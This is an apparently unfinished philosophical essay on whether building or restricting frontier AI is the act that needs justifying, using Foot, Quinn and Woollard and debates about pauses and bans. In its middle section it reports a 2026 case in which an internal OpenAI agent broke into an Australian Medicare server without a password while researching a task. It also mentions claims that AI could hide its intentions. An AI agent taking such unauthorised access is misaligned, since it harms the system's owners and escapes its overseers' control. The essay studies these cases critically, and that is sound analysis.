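# Building or restricting frontier AI: which is the act, and who must justify it

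## What it means to do harm, to allow it and to prevent a rescue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. Some people want states to restrict it by forbidding its development, delaying it or setting conditions on it. They fear that such systems will kill people, in the worst case everyone, and many of them treat building the systems as the act and not building them as mere restraint. A heading in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) expresses this view as "Averting doom by not building the doom machine". Opponents of restriction say that free people develop technology unless somebody stops them, so the ban is the act, and whoever wants it must defend it. Still others think that nothing should be decided by which option is called the act. The label matters to the debate because many ethicists hold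 that a person needs a better reason to do harm than to let harm happen. A side that can show that its opponents are the ones doing harm therefore gains an advantage before anyone has counted the lives at stake.

### Why doing harm needs the stronger justification

To do harm is to be part of the sequence of events that produces it, as when someone pushes a stranger into a river. To allow harm is to not stop it when one could have, as when someone on the bank leaves the stranger to drown. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the literature, dates the modern debate to a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot.

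In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot argued for the doctrine with two rescue cases. In both, a party in a jeep is hurrying to save five people from the tide. In Rescue I, the party hears of one more person in some other danger but has no time to save him too. In Rescue II, the one person is stuck on the narrow, rocky road ahead. He is in no danger except from the jeep, but the party can reach the five only by driving over him. If the party presses on, one person dies and five live in both cases, so the numbers cannot explain why most people think it may press on in Rescue I but must stop in Rescue II. Foot's explanation is that the party would start a fatal sequence of events in Rescue II, but would only let one run its course in Rescue I.

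The explanation relies on a distinction between negative duties not to harm or interfere with others and positive duties to help or protect them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, took the terms from the jurist John Salmond and argued that the duty to help others is generally less strict than the duty not to injure them. Foot thought there was "surely something wrong with us" because most people in rich countries let strangers in poor ones starve, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending the strangers poisoned food. Even the strictest positive duties give way sooner than negative ones. Parents must feed their starving children, for example, but may not commit murder to do it. Similarly, people may not take a neighbour's goods but need not help him keep them, though he ends up equally poor either way. Negative duties are still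 not absolute. Foot cites Elizabeth Anscombe's example of people who destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading.

The doctrine concerns how strong a reason someone needs to justify doing or allowing harm, which is a separate question from how badly they act when they lack that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example about privacy from the American philosopher Warren Quinn. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So a defender of the doctrine can accept that letting someone die is sometimes as bad as killing. Foot accepted this, holding that a man may murder his child by starvation as surely as by poison.

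Neither intention nor certainty distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a driver who runs over one person to avoid killing more kills without intending the death, while someone who lets a child drown to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed if they work. Someone who doesn't water a plant that no one else can water guarantees its death but only allows it. So an AI developer could not show that it had merely allowed a death by showing that it meant well or that the death was never certain. Whether a risk alone harms the people exposed to it is a separate question.

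*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that without the doctrine, morality would become either far more permissive or far more demanding. If killing were no harder to justify than declining to save, a permissive morality would allow people to kill to protect their personal projects, just as they may now decline to give up those projects for strangers. A demanding one would require them to make constant sacrifices to save lives. Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes decide whether a choice is right, still reject the doctrine.

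### Actions and omissions

People often confuse this distinction with the one between actions and omissions, which depends on whether somebody moves to bring a thing about. Foot's best-known example of how the two distinctions differ is an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. He may spend the evening in an armchair, but he still spoils the play, and he does so by an omission. It would be odd to say that he allowed it to be spoiled, as if it had already been going wrong and he had declined to step in.

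Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who thought the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing harm was much exaggerated, supplied the reverse case, in which someone acts but seems only to allow harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a donor calls an attorney to cancel a payment that would have kept a starving child alive. Although the call is certainly an action, the money is the donor's own, and cancelling the payment looks much like never having sent it, which most people would class as letting the child die.

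*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the distinction, treats the verdicts in both cases as open questions. It points out that if cancelling the payment counts as killing, people who set up automatic donations take on a liability that people who never give avoid. A reviewer who objected to a grant that was about to go through would also have to be careful.

In some examples, it is easier to tell doing harm from allowing it. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, borrows one from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement seizes a rich man's wallet, and the rich man chases him and grabs it back. Despite the chasing and grabbing, the rich man has only allowed the disfigurement. Bennett imagined a contrasting case, in which someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he keeps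 perfectly still and she suffocates. Intuitively, he does her harm even though he doesn't move.

A government that passes a law clearly acts, and a company that leaves a model unbuilt does not, but neither fact shows whether anyone has done harm. The difference between acting and not acting may still matter morally. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* concludes that there are two morally relevant distinctions, and that much of the disagreement over hard cases comes from treating them as one.

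### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Foot sorted cases by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm, such as the one a coroner identifies as the cause of death. A person may initiate the sequence, for example by putting poison in a drink, or sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, for example by feeding a dying fire until it reaches the next house. Enabling means removing an obstacle that was holding the sequence back. Foot's examples are pulling out a plug so that water flows and opening a door so that an animal gets out. Forbearing to prevent means not interrupting a sequence when one could, as when somebody could warn a man but lets him walk into a trap. For Foot, initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it.

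Foot admitted that the fatal sequence is not always easy to identify. If a man sets out across a desert with a barrel of water, and one enemy bores a hole in the barrel while another fills it with brine, no single fatal sequence stands out. In Quinn's more awkward case, a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it goes out rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man surely allows the death, but the neighbour was in no obvious danger until the help stopped, so allowing harm cannot require a threat that is already under way. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* replies that timing does not matter, only whether the sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, though it concedes that Foot never said what the right way is.

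To prevent a rescue is to stop a third party from saving someone who is already in danger. Suppose a child is drowning, a swimmer sets out to save her, and somebody on the bank holds the swimmer back. The person on the bank did not put the child in danger, but did more than watch. Philosophers disagree over whether preventing a rescue belongs with doing harm, with allowing harm or in a category of its own.

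Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, preferred an account closer to the distinction between action and inaction. It considers which of the agent's contributions most directly explains the harm. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action and allows harm if it is a failure to act. On this account, a mountain rescue worker allows Charlie's death if, while driving two injured men to hospital, he passes Charlie in the path of a rolling boulder. The driving explains the death only because it explains why the worker did not free Charlie, so the failure to free him is the more direct contribution. A worker who pushed the boulder at Charlie to clear the road would do harm. Quinn also attributed to a person the actions of objects that carry out that person's purposes. A passenger who could stop a train, but lets it crush someone on the track because he wants to reach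 his destination, therefore kills that person. Quinn argued that negative duties are stronger because a person has authority over his own body. If others were permitted to injure him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Bennett objected that the account relies on a notion of action that Quinn never explains, since pushing a boulder could equally be described as failing to leave it where it was.

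Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and asks which facts belong to them and which are only background conditions. Suppose Bob, who has a snakebite and must get to hospital, pushes a boulder out of his way and it crushes Victor. The push and the roll are positive facts, and each leads to the next, so Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob declines to park his car in its path, the relevant fact is negative (no car was there), and he allows harm. He also only allows harm if his car is already in the path and he drives it away, because his driving matters only through the absence of a barrier that was his. But if the car in the path is Victor's and Bob drives it away, he does harm, because Victor has lost his own protection and Woollard counts that loss as part of the sequence. The moral point of drawing the line here is to protect what belongs to people. A car that anyone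 may take whenever they need it is commonly owned, and the same goes for a body. For anything to be truly someone's own, others must not intrude on it, and its owner must not be bound to hand it over whenever someone else needs it more.

The actor in the armchair is a difficulty for this account, since his absence is a negative fact. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015), a review of Woollard's later book, reports the solution that a negative fact can be part of the sequence if it is contrary to what people normally presuppose, and people presuppose that actors turn up. Blair objects that someone who sets off a bomb that sucks the oxygen from the air does harm to those who suffocate, even in a war zone where such bombs have become routine. The objection seems sound for bombs, but expectations may still matter in less violent cases. If they do, they are hard to apply to AI,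 because the two sides disagree about whether ever more capable models are the normal course of events or a departure from it that somebody has to choose.

### A laboratory, a government, a bystander and a patient

To apply these accounts to AI, suppose that a laboratory can either train and release a frontier model or refrain, and that a government can either ban the model or not intervene. The released model might kill a bystander unconnected to the laboratory. It might also lead to a cure for a patient dying of a disease that nobody in the example caused.

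Training means running huge amounts of data through thousands of processors, often for months, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Release can mean selling access through an app, which the company can later shut off, or publishing the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Restraint is a laboratory's own choice not to build or release a model. The laboratory either never starts the training run or finishes it and doesn't release the model. Restriction is a rule the state imposes. A legislature might forbid training above a certain scale, or an agency might require safety tests before release, with inspections and penalties to enforce the rule.

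In ordinary talk, people blur these distinctions. In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage remarked that the measures described as slowing down AI seemed "pretty different in nature". His list included less investment in computing power, limits on access to it, moving staff from capabilities work to safety work, and more restraint in deployment. A company can move its own staff without asking anyone, but limiting every company's access to computing power requires someone able to enforce the limits. The claim that not building is mere restraint therefore fits a laboratory that holds back, but it fits a government ban poorly, because the government was not going to build anything and is stopping others from doing so.

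| Choice | Bystander whom the model might kill | Patient whom the model might cure |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trains and releases | Open | No harm; a chance of a cure |
| Laboratory refrains | No harm from this model | Allows harm |
| Government bans | Protection from this model | Open |
| Government stands by | Allows harm, if the model kills | No harm; a chance of a cure |

The example makes the bystander and the patient different people so that each one's claim is clear. Some people deny that they are different people in real life. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider the charge that delaying superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would lead to the deaths of people it would have saved. They answer that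 superintelligence would kill exactly the same people.

A laboratory that refrains leaves the patient with a disease it did not cause. Foot would say that it forbears to prevent the death. On Quinn's test, its most direct contribution is a failure to act, and on Woollard's, it is relevant to the death only because something it could have supplied is absent. The two tests disagree if the laboratory releases the model and then withdraws it while the patient's treatment depends on it. Withdrawal is an action, so it counts as doing harm on Quinn's test as it stands. On Woollard's, it counts as allowing harm as long as the model belongs to the laboratory, which is then in the same position as the donor with the telephone.

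A government that does nothing while the laboratory releases a dangerous model allows whatever harm the model does to the bystander. Merely allowing the harm does not excuse the government. Foot held that people have a stricter duty not to inflict injury than to prevent others from inflicting it, but she thought the duty to prevent it was also very strict.

Supporters of restriction point to the laboratory that releases the model and the bystander who dies. In the simplest version, the laboratory starts a sequence of events that reaches the bystander, so it has done harm. The case is less clear if a criminal used the model to kill, because Woollard notes that people do not typically say an agent has done harm when the sequence ran wholly through someone else's independent will. It is also less clear if a rival would have released the same model a month later, and on the day of release there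 is only a risk, not yet a victim. Quinn's train example, however, supports saying that the laboratory does harm if the model itself does the damage and the laboratory could switch it off but leaves it running for the sake of what it earns. The laboratory then resembles the passenger who lets the train go on because it is taking him where he wants to go.

Opponents of restriction emphasize the case of a patient whose disease a banned AI model might have helped to cure. The government did not cause the disease, but it does more than withhold its own help, because it forbids the laboratory to help. This resembles holding back a swimmer who would rescue a drowning person. The resemblance is weaker if the swimmer had not yet set out, and a laboratory that wants to train a model does not have a cure, only a tool that might help somebody find one.

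## The view that building frontier AI is the act

People who regard building as the act are thinking of bystanders. Nobody has to train a frontier model, and if a laboratory doesn't train one, bystanders are no worse or better off than before. In an online debate about speeding AI up, one critic asked, "Who gave AI labs the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people?" The critic assumes that the laboratories are doing something to those people. On this view, the laboratories must show that they may do it, and the 8 billion don't need anyone's permission to go on living without superintelligence.

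### Restraint as an ordinary choice

Grace argues that technology does not follow a fixed path. If it did, the view would be harder to hold, because anyone who declined to build the next technology would be obstructing the normal course of events. But Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that there are many machines people could build but never have, because nobody would gain from them. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world as soon as someone gave it a task, it would be just as useless to its makers, and it would not be strange if they never built it.

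Grace's better evidence is a list of technologies that probably have great economic value but people have slowed or left alone because of worries about safety or ethics. The first scientists to work with recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own research, then guidelines ruling out certain experiments. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, although it might make a country more competitive and Grace knows of no explicit agreement against it. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought".

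The list shows that leaving a technology unbuilt is possible and fairly common, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is mere restraint. The DNA researchers stopped themselves, but the Food and Drug Administration stopped other people, and some of those who died of strep A were like the patient whose cure a government forbids. Grace also mentions that someone who edited babies' genes in China went to prison. So restraint looks so ordinary partly because restriction is ordinary too. Grace doesn't claim that any particular way of slowing AI is justified, only that the first guess should be "probably".

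On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they reject the idea that it must do so now or never. They say developers could take the time to do the job properly while medical research continued with narrower AI tools. They compare rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because the mountain air is uncomfortable, when there are other ways down. They also object that nobody has asked the sick, or anyone else, whether they agree to the gamble.

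Much of this view's force comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone if developers rush. They accept that someone who doesn't expect this is in a different position. But if building were sure to kill everyone, a consequentialist would oppose it as firmly as anyone else, and it wouldn't matter which option was the act. The claim that building is the act matters most to people who think building might turn out very well or very badly.

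### The argument in steps

For those people, the argument from the duty not to harm can run as follows:

1. Everyone has a negative duty not to harm others, and it takes a stronger reason to override this duty than to decline to help.
2. If a developer builds a frontier system and the system goes on to harm people, the developer has done that harm.
3. Frontier systems may cause serious harm, and imposing a serious risk of doing harm needs the same kind of justification as doing it.
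4. A developer that holds back harms nobody by doing so. At worst, it fails to help.
5. Therefore, a developer that builds needs a strong reason, while one that holds back needs a much weaker one or none at all.

The conclusion leaves open whether builders have such a reason. A developer could accept every step and reply that its system is safe enough or will do enough good. Premise 1 is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which consequentialists reject. Premise 3 depends on how a risk affects the people exposed to it, which is a separate problem.

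One can also demand a justification without relying on premise 2. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AI with the flexible, general abilities of a human mind) requires a better reason than "we can, therefore we should". Klotz notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have had it for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves. Klotz combines this uncertainty about whether general intelligence helps a species survive with the precautionary principle, and concludes that proponents must show that the risks are manageable, but not that states should prohibit development. The survival of horseshoe crabs is weak evidence about what any particular laboratory will do to anyone. But other evidence of danger could support the precautionary step, which applies whether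 the developer does the harm or only allows it.

Premise 2 does matter to anyone who says that building is the act. How plausible it is depends on how the harm comes about.

### When the system itself does the damage

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. The agent was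 internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the agent to someone scaling a low fence and said, "It wasn't asked to." But doing harm unintentionally is still doing harm rather than allowing it.

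Quinn's passenger, who lets a train crush someone because it is taking him where he wants to go, seems the closest comparison, though an imperfect one. The agent broke into the portal during its task, so the intrusion served a purpose that OpenAI had given it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the passenger would not have killed if he had some other reason for not stopping the train and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it. The passenger also knows what is about to happen, whereas nothing in the published timeline suggests that anyone at OpenAI watched the break-in and let it continue.

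Quinn's train example is about people who fail to act, though, and OpenAI had trained the agent and set it to work without the usual safeguards. On Quinn's main test, OpenAI did harm if those actions explain the breach more directly than its failure to supervise the agent does. That could be disputed, but Foot's best-known example suggests the dispute may not matter. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless its driver turns it towards one. Foot held that the driver is choosing between killing one and killing five, so a driver who leaves the trolley on its course kills the five. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, replaced the driver with a bystander, who lets the five die if he doesn't intervene. A company that runs an AI agent is more like the driver than the bystander.

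Woollard's account leads to the same verdict on people who design machines that act by themselves. The training, the launch, the commands to the server and the copying of its files form a chain of positive facts that ends in an intrusion on something that belongs to somebody else. Frances Kamm, another defender of the distinction, holds that a person who is merely allowed to die loses only what he would have had with the help of the person who let him die. The Australian government didn't need OpenAI's help to have a secure server, so the intrusion by OpenAI's agent took away something the government would have had without that help.

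A developer could still argue that an AI agent has a will of its own, so the harm is done by an independent party. It could cite Foot, who classed opening a door so that an animal gets out as enabling. But the person who opens the door did not make the animal or give it a task. OpenAI did not make this argument. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and described how it intended to "take accountability". Premise 2 therefore looks strong when the system itself does the damage. However, the Medicare breach is evidence about who does the harm, not about how bad it might be. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach's direct implications minor.

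Australia's proposed response assigns responsibility differently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a government review suggested. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In Foot's terms, the offence treats the company as allowing what its model does. But the company has a duty to prevent the harm because it developed the model, so an ordinary bystander could not commit the offence.

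The offence would be narrower than premise 2. A company that took every reasonable step would have committed no crime if its model still did serious damage, though on the philosophical accounts it might have done harm. The law has good reason to stop there, because punishment usually requires some fault. But the gap shows that Australia can hold developers responsible without deciding whether they are the ones who do the harm. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the review by the prime minister's department that followed the breach, calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also warns that AI systems will probably go on behaving in ways that are hard to predict, monitor and control. That published warning will make it harder for the next developer to say that nobody could have expected such a breach.

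### When a user misuses the system

Suppose instead that a laboratory releases a model and a criminal uses it to plan a killing. Foot would probably class the release as enabling, and so as allowing harm, because it removes the obstacle of the criminal's lack of information or skill. Woollard's observation about sequences that run wholly through someone else's will supports the same conclusion. Her exception for barriers that belong to the victim doesn't apply, because the criminal's ignorance doesn't belong to the victim.

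If this is right, premise 2 is false for misuse, and the laboratory has at most broken a positive duty to protect people. That duty may be strict, but the argument in steps does not establish it. But the comparison with opening a door is imperfect, because an open door contributes nothing more, while a chatbot can keep answering a user's questions and adapt its advice to his plan. Most people would call a person who did that an accomplice. They would still say that the killer did the killing, but they wouldn't say that the accomplice had merely allowed it.

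The attorneys general of eight US states made allegations of this sort in separate suits filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "is hurting kids" and that its chatbot coaches people to commit suicide.

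The suits combine kinds of involvement in harm that philosophers distinguish. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states allege that the chatbot promoted violence and suicide, assisted with them or failed to discourage them. Failing to discourage a suicide would normally count as allowing it, while promoting one seems closer to doing harm. The states also blame the product's design, saying that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and humanlike to build trust and keep people using it. Designing a product is the company's own action, even when the harm also depends on what a user does next.

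The main charge avoids much of this difficulty because, as Bernard and Hendrix report, it concerns unfounded claims of safety, many of them made to parents. If OpenAI misled its customers, it did so itself, whoever was responsible for a later injury. This may be a sound way to bring a case, but a victory for the states would show only that a developer may not sell a dangerous product as a safe one, not that a developer does the harm whenever someone misuses its model.

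Two parts of the suits go beyond products already on sale. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, under which a company may have to answer for developing a system before any customer uses it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. These demands are close to the conclusion of the argument in steps, and to the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a ban until certain conditions are met. The states are seeking a court order, so they would be restricting the company, not just asking it to restrain itself.

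OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". OpenAI listed its precautions, as a company would if accused of taking too little care, and didn't blame users or deny that a developer is responsible for their safety. The courts must decide whether the precautions were adequate, but a developer that accepts a duty to take them has already given up the idea that a tool's maker bears no responsibility.

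### When many firms contribute

OpenAI's remark about the whole industry raises a harder problem for premise 2, which covers only a single developer and a single system. Suppose ten firms each release agents that send a few requests to a hospital's computers. The computers could handle the requests from any one firm but not from all ten, so they fail and a patient dies. Each firm has made a positive contribution that reached the hospital, so on Woollard's account each seems to be part of the harmful sequence. But no firm's contribution would have killed anyone by itself. As with Foot's desert traveller and his two enemies, no single sequence is clearly the fatal one.

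Competition produces a different kind of case. Suppose nine firms rush their models to market, and a tenth cuts its safety tests to keep up and releases a model that kills someone. The nine helped create the pressure, but it led to the death through the tenth firm's decision to give in, so if any of the firms did the harm, the tenth did. The Australian review mentions the same pressure when it says that market incentives reward companies for developing more capable systems quickly.

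So premise 2 applies well to a firm whose own model does the damage, less clearly to a firm that supplies a fraction of a shared harm, and badly to one that merely makes its rivals hurry. It may be more accurate to say that the industry does the harm, but an industry cannot decide to hold back as a company can. Its members would have to agree to it or ask a government to bind them all, and some have come close to asking. ABC News reports that the heads of major AI firms, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, pleaded with the United Nations in September 2026 to regulate the technology they were developing. A firm that asks for regulation while continuing to build may be sincere, since it may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. It is a further question whether a rival's readiness to build the same system excuses a developer.

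### Stopping oneself and stopping everyone

Premise 4 covers a laboratory that doesn't train its own model, but not a government that forces every laboratory to do the same. Even if not building needs no justification, it doesn't follow that a law against building needs none.

Grace's partial answer is that slowing AI need not involve much force. People could choose not to work on AI or fund it, and try to persuade researchers and funders to do the same. Laboratories could agree in advance on precautions for particular situations. Scientific journals could confirm that a result was correct and record who found it first, without publishing the details. Social norms can also coordinate people without a central authority. Grace gives the example that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people find them more beautiful than modern ones.

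Measures like these leave each developer to decide for itself, so they are forms of restraint, or attempts to encourage it. They are least reliable when the danger is greatest, because a custom against building a machine that could kill everyone would fail if one capable developer ignored it, whereas the custom against Victorian dress survives even if a few people wear top hats. Supporters of restriction who fear extinction therefore have reason to want something stronger, and Grace's list includes regulating the production and trade of computing power.

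Supporters of a ban can defend the use of force by pointing to whom it is used against. Holding back a swimmer on his way to rescue a child is very different from holding back someone who is about to push her in. If premises 2 and 3 are true, a reckless developer resembles the second person, and a government that stops it is protecting people from harm. This is the best defence of a ban for someone who believes in the duty not to harm, and it accepts that the government is acting.

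But the defence works only against developers that would otherwise do harm or impose a serious risk of it, and a ban usually also stops developers whose systems would have hurt nobody. The government may be unable to tell in advance which ones those are. Grace writes that asking for slower AI can feel like impeding someone else's project, and so can seem to carry "a higher burden of proof than just working on your own thing". She lists this feeling among the motives that may have kept people worried about AI from considering a slowdown. The feeling is a poor reason not to discuss a slowdown at all, but it is accurate about a ban, which interferes with people who have not yet harmed anyone, even if the danger is great enough to justify doing so.

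## The view that restricting frontier AI is the act

Opponents of restriction think first of developers, whom a ban would stop even though they have hurt nobody. Many add that sick people would suffer too, because they would wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped find.

### The presumption in favour of liberty

The complaint on the developer's behalf rests on the liberal principle that freedom is the starting point and anyone who would limit it must justify doing so, especially if they would use coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberalism traces this principle to John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that people are naturally free to order their actions "without asking leave". John Stuart Mill placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty", Joel Feinberg and John Rawls agreed, and Gerald Gaus called the idea the Fundamental Liberal Principle.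 According to the same entry, the principle applies to governments too, so there must be a reason why citizens should defer to anyone's authority at all.

There is also a practical case for the principle. If people had to justify every act in advance, they would need to answer every objection anyone might think of, whereas a person objecting to an act needs only one good objection.

*Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in a libertarian encyclopedia, contrasts rules that list prohibitions, which let people do anything not listed, with rules that list permissions, which let them do only what is listed. A law against training runs above a certain size is a prohibition, while a law requiring a licence for every frontier model works by permission. The entry adds that neither way of writing rules proves which presumption is right. So we can't tell whether governments should license AI models from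 the fact that they license new medicines or have rarely licensed software.

Some writers reject the principle itself. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018), replying to the philosopher Nicholas Capaldi, argues that people may be entitled to certain liberties without being entitled to liberty in general by default. Societies attach strong presumptions to particular liberties, and often violate even those. American authorities, for example, routinely confiscate property and leave the owner to prove that no tax was due. If this is right, opponents of a ban have to show that training frontier models is one of the particular freedoms that deserve special protection. Right-to-compute laws try to give that status to the use of computers. Publishing an algorithm has a good claim to protection as speech, but the claim is weaker for running a data centre, which looks more like operating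 a factory.

### Coerced developers and patients who wait

With the presumption in place, the argument against a ban can run as follows:

1. People may do as they choose unless there is a good enough reason to stop them, and anyone who would stop them by force must supply that reason.
2. People who develop frontier AI are exercising this freedom.
3. A ban stops them by force or the threat of it.
4. A ban also deprives patients and others of benefits that developers would have brought them.
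5. Therefore, whoever wants a ban must justify it, with a reason strong enough to outweigh both the coercion and the lost benefits.

The first three premises are enough to require a justification from the government, and premise 4 requires a stronger one. When people say that a ban does harm, they often combine two separate complaints, that it coerces developers and that it leaves patients worse off. A ban on a model with no medical use would coerce its developer without affecting patients, whereas a laboratory that stopped work voluntarily would coerce nobody but might leave patients as badly off as a ban of the same length would.

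Premise 2 seems less natural when so few people are developing AI. Matthew Barnett, who helped found the AI company Mechanize and has argued against a pause since 2023, concedes that "only a small number of people" are deciding whether to develop it. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. In its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he complains that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". But a presumption that protected only popular activities would be of little use. Most inventors have never asked humanity for permission, and Aguirre's complaint is serious only if AI developers are endangering humanity.

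### Deaths from AI "prevented from existing"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated premise 4 most bluntly in his essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI "prevented from existing" could have averted them.

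Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and people who want a ban don't want patients to die. The phrase "any deceleration" is also too broad for the argument. It would cover a laboratory that delayed its own model for another month of safety tests, which the laboratory is free to do under the presumption in favour of liberty. A more careful version would apply only to people who forcibly stop others from developing a cure.

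404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* objects that Andreessen misrepresents his critics, most of whom like technology and want a say in how companies use it. It says that governments, users and businesses normally decide this together, whereas Andreessen would leave it to markets, which favour investors like him. Barnett could also be suspected of self-interest, since he admits that he stands to profit from faster AI, though he says that he formed his views before he had any such prospect. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that delay would lead to no deaths.

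Barnett has made a more careful version of the claim. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Barnett, commenting on the paper, wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm to billions of currently living people" by delaying medical progress. He compared a government that imposes a pause to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. He acknowledged that his case for speeding AI up "depends in large part on the risk being low", a condition missing from Andreessen's sentence about murder.

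Barnett also argues that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. If so, AI would drive most progress in other fields too, and people who say they support every technology except AI would in effect be stopping nearly all progress. The comparison depends on that forecast. It is also a much stronger argument against a pause than against regulation in general, because governments have imposed safety rules on wiring and power stations without giving up electricity.

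### How much force a restriction uses

Premise 3 is plainly true of a ban, but many measures that slow AI down use less force, and one uses hardly any. The table lists the main kinds from least to most forceful.

| Measure | What the state does | What a developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a subsidy | Stops paying | Build with private money |
| Liability | Makes developers pay for damage they cause | Build and release, but pay if things go wrong |
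| Compulsory insurance | Penalises firms that have no cover | Build and release, if an insurer agrees |
| Licence to release | Forbids release until an agency approves | Build, then wait for approval |
| Temporary ban on large training runs | Forbids the runs for a fixed period and inspects data centres | Work on smaller models |
| Indefinite worldwide ban | Forbids the runs everywhere and puts pressure on countries that refuse to join | Work on whatever the ban leaves out |

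Withdrawing a subsidy forbids nothing, so it isn't strictly a restriction. If anything, the presumption in favour of liberty counts against the subsidy, because compulsory taxes fund it. Liability does use force, but on behalf of someone who has already been harmed. A developer can still take the risk, as long as it compensates the victims for their losses. Coercion is therefore a weak objection to either measure, even though both could delay a cure.

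A measure can be more severe than its name suggests. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett 2023) points out that Americans may still legally build nuclear power plants, but that the country's nuclear capacity has been almost flat since 1990, in part because regulators could keep tightening the rules. An AI licence would work like a ban if no firm could obtain one, and so would compulsory insurance if no insurer would cover the risk of a catastrophe. Limits on the supply of processors also affect firms they aren't aimed at, because, as Barnett notes, companies that train robots need the same chips.

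Temporary measures can also become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Barnett expects the same of any pause that lasts until developers prove their systems safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he knew of no method that could prove it wasn't.

### What it would take to keep a ban in place

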